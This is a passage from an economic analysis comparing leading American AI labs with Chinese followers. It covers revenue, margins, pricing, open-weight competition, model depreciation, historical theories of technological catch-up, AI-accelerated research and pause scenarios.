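The table below breaks down the roughly tenfold revenue gap between the two American leaders and six Chinese developers. The revenue figures come from a report by Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu for Epoch AI, which Stewart summarizes in the group's October newsletter. The margins and valuations come from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), as reported by 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of serving customers, but not the cost of research.

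| Company | Annualized revenue | Gross margin | Company's value ÷ annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% | 21 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | – | 34 |
| ByteDance (AI models) | $4.0 billion | – | – |
| Alibaba (AI models) | $2.4 billion | – | – |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | $1.8 billion | 26% | 46 |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion | – | 50 |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion | 45% | 163 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% | – |

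Rhodium puts DeepSeek's revenue at $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Investors value DeepSeek at about 74 times its revenue using Epoch AI's figure, or 163 times using Rhodium's.

The gap is even wider after the cost of serving customers. At these margins, Anthropic has about $42 billion a year left for research and everything else, and Z.ai has about $470 million.

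Both listed Chinese labs made heavy losses before going public. According to its prospectus, Zhipu had an adjusted loss of about 1.75 billion yuan ($245 million) on revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025, or about nine yuan per yuan of revenue. By a similar measure, MiniMax lost about $3.50 per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of that year. OpenAI also lost money in the first half of 2025, when The Information reported an operating loss of $7.8 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion, or $1.80 per dollar.

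These ratios are probably out of date, because Zhipu's revenue has since grown more than thirtyfold. But followers still depend heavily on investors. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, nearly six times their combined annualized revenue.

Followers' models can be heavily used even when their revenues are small. In the week ending 22 November, Chinese models handled 53% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and Fortune reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate AI purchases by American businesses.

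MiniMax's consumer apps had 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only 6% of them paid, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7%. These figures come from *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of Ho and Wu's report. ChatGPT had a similar share of paying users in 2025, about 5%. The two companies' products differ more in price. A standard plan for MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan (about $8) a month, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20.

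### Are followers cheaper?

CAISI compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of an American model of similar ability. It excluded American models that did much worse on public tests or cost much more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The result depends on the task because the two companies price tokens differently.

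| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input already stored from an earlier request | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

A task with 100,000 tokens of new input and 20,000 of output costs about 24 cents with V4 Pro and 17 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. If the model also rereads two million stored tokens, as it might in a long coding job, the task costs 27 cents with V4 Pro and 32 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

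DeepSeek therefore has a modest price advantage over models of similar ability, but leaders can also sell small models cheaply. The large savings people attribute to Chinese models usually come from comparing them with a leader's most expensive model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

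Followers also raise their prices as they approach the frontier. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at roughly $12 per million tokens, close to the price of Anthropic's mid-tier models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

### Giving the weights away

A follower that publishes its weights has to compete with companies that sell the same model without having paid to develop it. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash and began selling access on OpenRouter at half price. Within a day, 12 other companies were selling it too. By 15 September there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Z.ai. Total use of the model had risen 17%, but Z.ai's share had fallen from 88% to 22%, and its daily traffic was down 70%.

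This is Teece's argument in a new industry, with chips and customers as the complementary assets. Ho and Wu also estimate that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. If the 8% figure covers the whole market and DeepSeek earns $1 billion a year, other companies earn more than $11 billion a year from its models. That seems too high, so the figure may cover only part of the market.

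DeepSeek seems to earn a gross margin of 70% to 80% on API access to its V4 models because it serves them very efficiently. Its overall company margin is lower.

Moonshot has tried to recover some of the money that goes to hosts. Its license for K3 requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a commercial agreement, and Reuters reported that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of cloud companies' revenue from K3. The license may be hard to enforce, partly because it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights.

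Alibaba and ByteDance are in a better position because they own complementary assets. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services reached $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its chief executive says open models increase demand for computing. ByteDance's video model makes short dramas cheaper to produce, and the producers then buy advertising on ByteDance's apps. Meta can also earn a return on its models through advertising. For these companies, following may pay even if the model loses money.

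### How quickly a model loses its value

Leaders also have to earn their return quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. After a launch period of about a month, a typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Its price hardly changed. Customers left because better models appeared, and newer models from other developers took about four-fifths of the lost share.

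A frontier model's share of use halved in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play, but it did not decline in translation. A small lead in capability evidently matters more to programmers than to translators.

The market was growing, so a model's dollar revenue fell less than its market share. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the typical model's dollar revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78% in its first year.

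The rivals in this study include other leaders, so followers didn't take all of the lost share. Zhang and colleagues estimate separately what would happen if every company with proprietary models stopped improving them while the open-weight alternative continued to improve:

yearly loss of share = sensitivity of demand to capability × alternative's market share × yearly growth of the frontier

With these estimates, the natural logarithm of each company's share would fall by 2.74 × 0.19 × 1.03, or a little over 0.5, in a year, a loss of about 41% of its share. A single developer that stopped while everyone else continued would lose about 87%.

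The 41% rests on doubtful assumptions. In the model, the open alternative stays a fixed fraction behind a frontier that keeps advancing, even though the proprietary companies have stopped. If followers learn much of what they know from leaders, their progress would probably slow. The market share of 0.19 also covers free services, small models and others that the researchers couldn't match to test scores. Most paid use of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's main models counts as ordinary competition instead, so the estimate may miss much of the pressure from open weights.

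OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most customers, by editing one line of code. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly, which gives leading labs longer to recover their costs.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a 60% gross margin, a model earns back its development cost if its annualized revenue a month after launch is about 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost. A model that cost $1 billion to develop would need roughly $3 billion in annualized revenue. At Z.ai's 26% margin, the company's entire $1.8 billion of revenue would earn back only $250 million to $300 million in development costs.

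A leader's research stays useful for longer than any one model, because the leader applies what it learned to the next one. When a new release puts a developer ahead of the other leading labs, its lead takes roughly 12 to 17 months to halve. A company can therefore lose money on one model and still recover its research spending over several.

### A follower eight months behind

An example shows how the premium for the newest model and the speed of imitation determine which labs recover their spending. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on research for a new model, and a follower spends $200 million to match it. Customers want 20 million tasks a month that only a model this good can do, and each task costs $2 to serve. The leader charges $10 per task until the follower matches it, and then both charge $4 and split the tasks evenly. The model stays on sale for 16 months, the median that Zhang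 and colleagues found.

The leader makes $160 million a month while it is alone. After that, each company makes $20 million a month.

| Leader's first price | Follower arrives after | Leader's profit after research | Follower's profit after research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 8 months | +$440 million | −$40 million |
| $10 | 4 months | −$120 million | +$40 million |
| $10 | 2 months | −$400 million | +$80 million |
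| $6 | 8 months | −$200 million | −$40 million |

The leader needs almost five months alone on the market to recover its costs if it charges $10, and more than eleven if it charges $6. The follower has to arrive within six months to profit. Both can make money if the leader can charge $10 and the follower takes between five and six months. A follower that takes eight months loses money, even though it spent only a fifth as much on research as the leader.

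The follower would do worse if imitation cost 65% of what the leader spent, the average that Mansfield and his coauthors found. It would spend $650 million and couldn't recover it even if it matched the leader on the first day. More followers would also reduce each one's share of sales.

The $4 price may also be too high. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter. At that rate, a $10 task costs about $1.80 after eight months, so a late follower enters a market where prices are already much lower. Lower serving costs would offset some of the price drop.

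### If leaders can't recover their costs

In the example, the leader earns an extra $140 million for each month it is alone at the $10 price. The follower loses only $20 million of that, and customers pay the other $120 million through higher prices. When imitation is quick, most of the return the leader loses goes to customers, and a small part goes to the follower.

Leaders have a strong reason to slow imitation. If hiding a model's reasoning extends the follower's lag from four months to six, the leader makes a $160 million profit instead of a $120 million loss. Withholding the model makes less commercial sense, unless the leader can earn enough by using it internally.

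Leaders might also invest less. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a stronger rival reduces the gain from improving an AI model unless that AI model already has more than about 68% of the market, and none did. But Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2005, using data on British companies, that competition encourages innovation among firms at similar technological levels, because each tries to get ahead of the others, and discourages it among firms that are far behind.

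So far, investment has not fallen. Rhodium Group estimates that American data center investment will reach about $800 billion in 2026, compared with $139 billion for AI infrastructure in China. Much of this spending serves customers rather than research, but companies would be unlikely to spend so much if they expected followers to wipe out their returns.

Investment could still be lower than would be best for society. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit a developer takes from rivals by improving its model is worth only 74% of the benefit that customers get without paying for it. They expect that figure to fall to 51% if the gap between the frontier and the best open model narrows, so leaders would capture even less of the value they create. The estimate doesn't allow for rivals changing their plans in response. If leaders slowed their research, followers would have less to copy,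 which would raise the followers' costs.

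## Whether catching up can become overtaking

A follower can make money for years without ever leading. To pass the leader it needs more than imitation, because there is less to copy as the gap closes and nothing left to copy once the two are level. If a follower both copies and does its own research, as in Gan's equation, the gap settles at

gap = (leader's speed − follower's own speed) ÷ copying rate

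Suppose the leader gains 20 ECI points a year, the follower's own research adds 12, and the copying rate is 1 a year. The gap settles at 8 points. Doubling the copying rate cuts the gap to 4, but no copying rate eliminates it. The follower passes the leader only if its own research adds more than 20 points a year, so a theory of overtaking has to explain how a poorer and less experienced lab could improve faster through its own research than the leader does.

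### When a leader ignores a better technology

In 1993 the economists Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon proposed that a leading country's experience with an older technology can stop it from adopting the next one. Suppose its workers earn $50 a day and make 10 units each with a familiar method, so each unit costs $5 in wages. A new method yields only 6 units a day until workers have practiced it, which raises the cost to $8.33 a unit, so the leader's firms don't adopt it. In a poorer country, workers earn $20 a day and make 3 units with the old method, at $6.67 each. The new method cuts that to $3.33, so firms there adopt it. If practice eventually raises output to 20 units a day, the poorer country's workers end up twice as productive as the leader's.

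The theory has four conditions:

- wages are much lower in the follower country;
- experienced producers find the new method worse at first;
- experience with the old method is of little use with the new one;
- the new method eventually becomes much better.

It also assumes that what one firm learns soon benefits every firm in its country, so no firm will accept early losses to master the new method, because its competitors would share the gains.

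The British soda industry fits this pattern fairly well. British firms had spent decades refining the Leblanc process when a Belgian, Ernest Solvay, developed a cheaper one in the 1860s. Most of them kept their Leblanc plants, while German producers, who had fewer old plants to protect, switched sooner. But experience with the old method did not keep the whole British industry from seeing the value of the new one. Brunner Mond adopted Solvay's process in the 1870s and prospered.

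### Openings for latecomers

Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued in 1988 that followers have their best chance when a technology is new. Plants are still small and nobody has much experience, so a newcomer mainly needs scientific knowledge, which universities often teach openly, and a country with suitable suppliers and services. As the technology develops, entry requires more capital and experience. Once the technology is mature, a latecomer can buy standard equipment, but little is left to improve.

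Synthetic dyes are a good example of a follower overtaking the leader. William Perkin discovered the first commercially successful one in London in 1856, and Britain had both the coal tar to make dyes and the largest textile industry to buy them. Germany had more trained chemists. Its firms built research laboratories, and one of them, BASF, spent about 18 million marks on synthetic indigo before selling any in 1897. By 1913 German companies made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes.

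South Korea's success in memory chips fits only in part. Samsung licensed an old design in 1983 and ten years later was the world's largest memory chip maker. A new generation of chips arrived about every three years and required new factories, which gave latecomers repeated chances to enter. In the early 1990s, while many rivals hesitated, Samsung moved from 6-inch silicon wafers to 8-inch ones, which have 1.8 times the area and so yield more chips each. But memory factories were already very expensive, and Samsung could enter because it belonged to a conglomerate that could absorb years of losses. That is nearly the opposite of entering while plants are cheap.

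The Soviet Union does not fit this pattern. It had an opening when computers were new, with excellent mathematicians, plenty of capital and its own designs, but it chose to imitate. In the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, and wound down much of its original work. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the next series.

### Giving up the policies that worked

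In 2006 Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti explained why a country might make that mistake. In their model a country can organize its economy for imitation or for innovation. With illustrative numbers, if *a* is its technology as a share of the frontier's, its share in the next period is

- 0.32 + 0.60*a* if it concentrates on imitation;
- 0.20 + 0.80*a* if it concentrates on innovation.

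At 40% of the frontier, the country reaches 56% by imitating but only 52% by innovating. At 70%, it reaches 74% by imitating and 76% by innovating. It should therefore switch from imitation to innovation at 60%. If it never switches, it stalls at 80%.

Imitation depends on large investments by established firms, so a government can speed it up by protecting those firms and lending to them. Innovation depends more on replacing weak managers and letting new companies in. Switching from the first policy to the second is politically difficult because firms that have grown rich under protection can lobby to keep it.

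The Soviet record looks like a failure to switch. By Angus Maddison's estimates, Soviet income per head rose from about 30% of the American level in 1950 to 36% in 1973, then fell back to 30% by 1990. Korea's case is less clear. It let several big conglomerates fail after its 1997 financial crisis, but Samsung had passed its Japanese rivals years earlier, under the old system. In this model, even a country that switches at the right time only catches up, because the frontier is by definition the best technology anyone has.

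An AI lab faces a similar choice between collecting a leader's outputs and running its own experiments. Chinese organizations are finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' outputs, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. A lab that is well behind should train on a leader's outputs. This becomes a trap only if it crowds out original research, and Z.ai's heavy spending on experiments suggests that hasn't happened there.

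### Have followers opened new lines?

The theory of Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon applies poorly to AI. A lab keeps much of what it learns from a new method, so it has a reason to accept early losses on one. It can also test the method on a small model, which takes little compute. Its experience with older methods remains useful, since a reasoning model needs a well-trained base model. The biggest change of the past few years, the reasoning model, came from OpenAI, which was then the leader.

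Overtaking does happen, though. Anthropic was clearly behind OpenAI when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and it now holds the ECI record. It concentrated on programming and released a coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. OpenAI had seen the opportunity too, and released a competing agent two months later. But Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, and Amazon and Google gave it money and chips. Anthropic was a rich lab near the front, and its move ahead owes little to backwardness.

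Among labs further behind, releasing open weights comes closest to a technology that leaders have reason to refuse, because Chinese labs had less revenue to lose by letting other companies sell their models. But openness doesn't make a model more capable, so open weights don't yet have the long-run superiority that the theory requires.

Gul's example of ByteDance in AI video is a better case of a follower passing the leaders in one field. Nothing similar has happened in general ability. Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI.

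### AI that speeds up AI research

The argument for a growing lead begins with the use of AI in AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

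METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

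The estimated speed-up depends heavily on when the faster trend begins, because the run of results is short and steep. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's earlier data showed growth rising 1.86-fold if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it came at the next model, Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's own statements are close to METR's estimate. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic also said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who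 works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

Followers use AI too, including Claude, so the leader can speed up without extending its lead. Suppose AI doubles the leader's pace from 14 points a year to 28, while followers, with older models and fewer chips, speed up only to 21. A 7-point gap, which is a six-month lag at the old pace, grows to 14 points after one year and 21 after two. At the leader's new pace, those gaps are lags of six and nine months. If followers also double their pace, the gap stays at 7 points and the lag falls to three months.

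METR's study doesn't settle which of these is happening. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. The drop could mean that other labs gained less from AI. It could also mean, as METR suggested, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

Some of the acceleration may also have come from methods that spread to followers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that, on three of four measures, the best fit is a separate trend for reasoning models that is two to three times as steep as the trend for other models. It finds no acceleration on the fourth. Followers had reasoning models within months of o1, so this kind of progress sped up both them and the leaders.

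### Private models and bigger budgets

Leaders would gain more from AI than followers if they kept their best research tools to themselves. The blogger Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when recent internal models are included. Anthropic's engineers can use those models before people outside the company can.

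Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things that would help its rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

Compute adds to this advantage, because a lab with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. This is close to the square root of 3.5, the relationship Gan assumed. If the estimate is right, a Chinese lab that caught up would immediately start to fall behind again.

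Researchers' output can also grow faster than research itself. In a July note, METR (2026) considered what follows if Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code. If coding used to take half their time, a standard economic formula gives

8^0.5 = 2.8

times as much output per researcher. The calculation assumes the code is as good as before. Experiments still need chips, so a lab that automates its coding may gain less speed than the formula suggests, and a follower with few chips would probably gain less than a leader.

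Revenue pays for those chips. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized eightfold rate when Todd calculated it in 2026 (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Z.ai's revenue has grown even faster, but from such a tiny base that Anthropic and OpenAI can each add more revenue in a few months than Z.ai earns in total.

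It is well established that AI is speeding up research at one leading lab. Private models and larger budgets are good reasons to expect followers to gain less, but the measured lags don't show this yet.

### Meek models

In 2025 Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT made the opposite argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compared a frontier developer that spends more on training every year with a "meek" developer whose budget never grows. Both benefit from cheaper computing and better shared methods. A language model's avoidable prediction error, or loss, falls more and more slowly as compute rises, so the difference between the two developers is

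loss gap = *A*(*C*_meek)^(−*α*) − *A*(*C*_frontier)^(−*α*)

where *C* is effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, and *A* and *α* are constants. Both terms shrink toward zero, so after an initial rise the gap does too.

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that the conclusion depends on the measure. They assume that each year hardware gives 1.36 times as much computing per dollar, better methods multiply its effect by 2.8, and the frontier developer also triples its spending. Effective compute then grows 3.8-fold a year for the meek developer and 11.4-fold for the frontier one. They estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. If both developers start by failing 20% of tasks, these figures imply the following.

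| Years | Frontier error rate | Meek error rate | Difference in points | Meek errors per frontier error | Meek developer's time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.4% | 13.2% | 3.8 | 1.4 | 11 months |
| 4 | 4.5% | 8.8% | 4.3 | 2.0 | 22 months |
| 10 | 0.47% | 2.55% | 2.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 years |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.32% | 0.3 | 30 | 9 years |

After 20 years, the meek developer scores almost as high as the leader on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, but it still makes 30 times as many errors and is nine years behind.

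Fogelson and colleagues call a measure *P* meek if, for any starting compute *C*₀ and any two growth rates *b* > *a* > 1,

*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀) → 0 as *t* grows

and "mighty" if the gap persists. Any measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers approach the same ceiling. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow. The ECI is roughly proportional to log *C*, so by that measure a developer with a fixed budget falls further behind forever.

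Closely related measures can fall on opposite sides of this line. If a task has many steps and a model makes an error on a fraction *ε* of them, the longest task it can finish with probability *q* has about

−ln *q* ÷ *ε*

steps. At a 50% success rate, an error rate of 1% allows 69 steps and one of 0.1% allows 693. A programmer who checks the code every hour will eventually see little difference between the two models, while one who wants to hand over a month's work will see a large one. Chess has the same property. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, but a stronger engine still beats a weaker one.

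The measure also affects policy. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through a particular procedure, withholding chips from a developer only delays the danger. Fogelson and colleagues think chip controls can preserve a lasting gap where further improvement is always valuable, as it may be in a contest between attackers and defenders.

Of the model's assumptions, the fixed budget fits follower labs least well. DeepSeek and Moonshot are buying more compute, and if their spending grew as fast as the leaders', the gap would stay constant on the ECI instead of widening. It could narrow if the leaders' revenue stopped growing quickly enough to pay for larger training runs. On the other hand, leaders keep some methods secret, which slows the shared progress that meek developers depend on. None of this leads to overtaking, because the developer with more effective compute is never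 behind in this model, so a customer who always buys the best AI model would still choose the leader.

### If leaders slowed down or stopped selling

In September 2026 several technology executives called for slower development of frontier AI on safety grounds, which raises the question of what followers would do if leaders slowed. In a LessWrong post titled *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, spies and returning researchers, and the use of American models as tools.

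Two followers with the same gap can rely on borrowing to very different degrees. Suppose the leader gains 20 points a year and both followers stay 8 points behind. One gains 12 points a year from its own work and 8 from borrowing, while the other gains 5 from its own work and 15 from borrowing. As before, borrowing shrinks in proportion to the gap.

| What changes | Mostly homegrown follower: gap after a year | Later | Mostly borrowing follower: gap after a year | Later |
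|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | Stays at 8 | 8 | Stays at 8 |
| Leader slows to 10 points a year | 1.7 | Passes the leader after 19 months | 3.5 | Settles at 2.7 |
| Borrowing stops | 16 | Keeps growing | 23 | Keeps growing |
| Leader slows and borrowing stops | 6 | Passes the leader after 4 years | 13 | Keeps growing |

How much a follower relies on its own research hardly matters in a short pause. If the leader stopped completely for a month, either follower would narrow the gap from 8 points to about 6.4. This supports the argument in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) that a one-month American slowdown would not risk the lead. A two-year pause would risk it if the follower's own research is strong.

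The two parts are harder to separate than the table suggests. A Chinese engineer who uses Claude to write training code is doing homegrown research with an American tool, so losing access would slow the lab's own work as well as its copying. The US-derived part also wouldn't disappear all at once. Smuggled chips would keep running even if American companies stopped selling access to their models, and a returning researcher would still know how to choose good experiments.

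tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to restrict. Parrack emphasizes compute instead, and argues that a leading American lab could match a Chinese lab's research speed with a fraction of its chips and spend the rest on safety and security. But Parrack also warns that the American lead is largely an illusion if China can steal model weights, since a theft could erase most of it overnight.

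Nobody has measured how much of any Chinese lab's progress comes from borrowing and how much from its own research. GLM-5.3's hacking ability, which Z.ai achieved without access to Mythos, suggests that the lab's own work contributes a good deal, though it still learned from other American models. The restrictions of late 2026 should provide better evidence. If leaders block most distillation and the new rule on rented chips holds, a lab that depends mainly on borrowing should fall behind quickly, perhaps to the nine months Ahmed warned about. One that depends mainly on its own research should lose much less ground, although losing rented chips would slow that research too.
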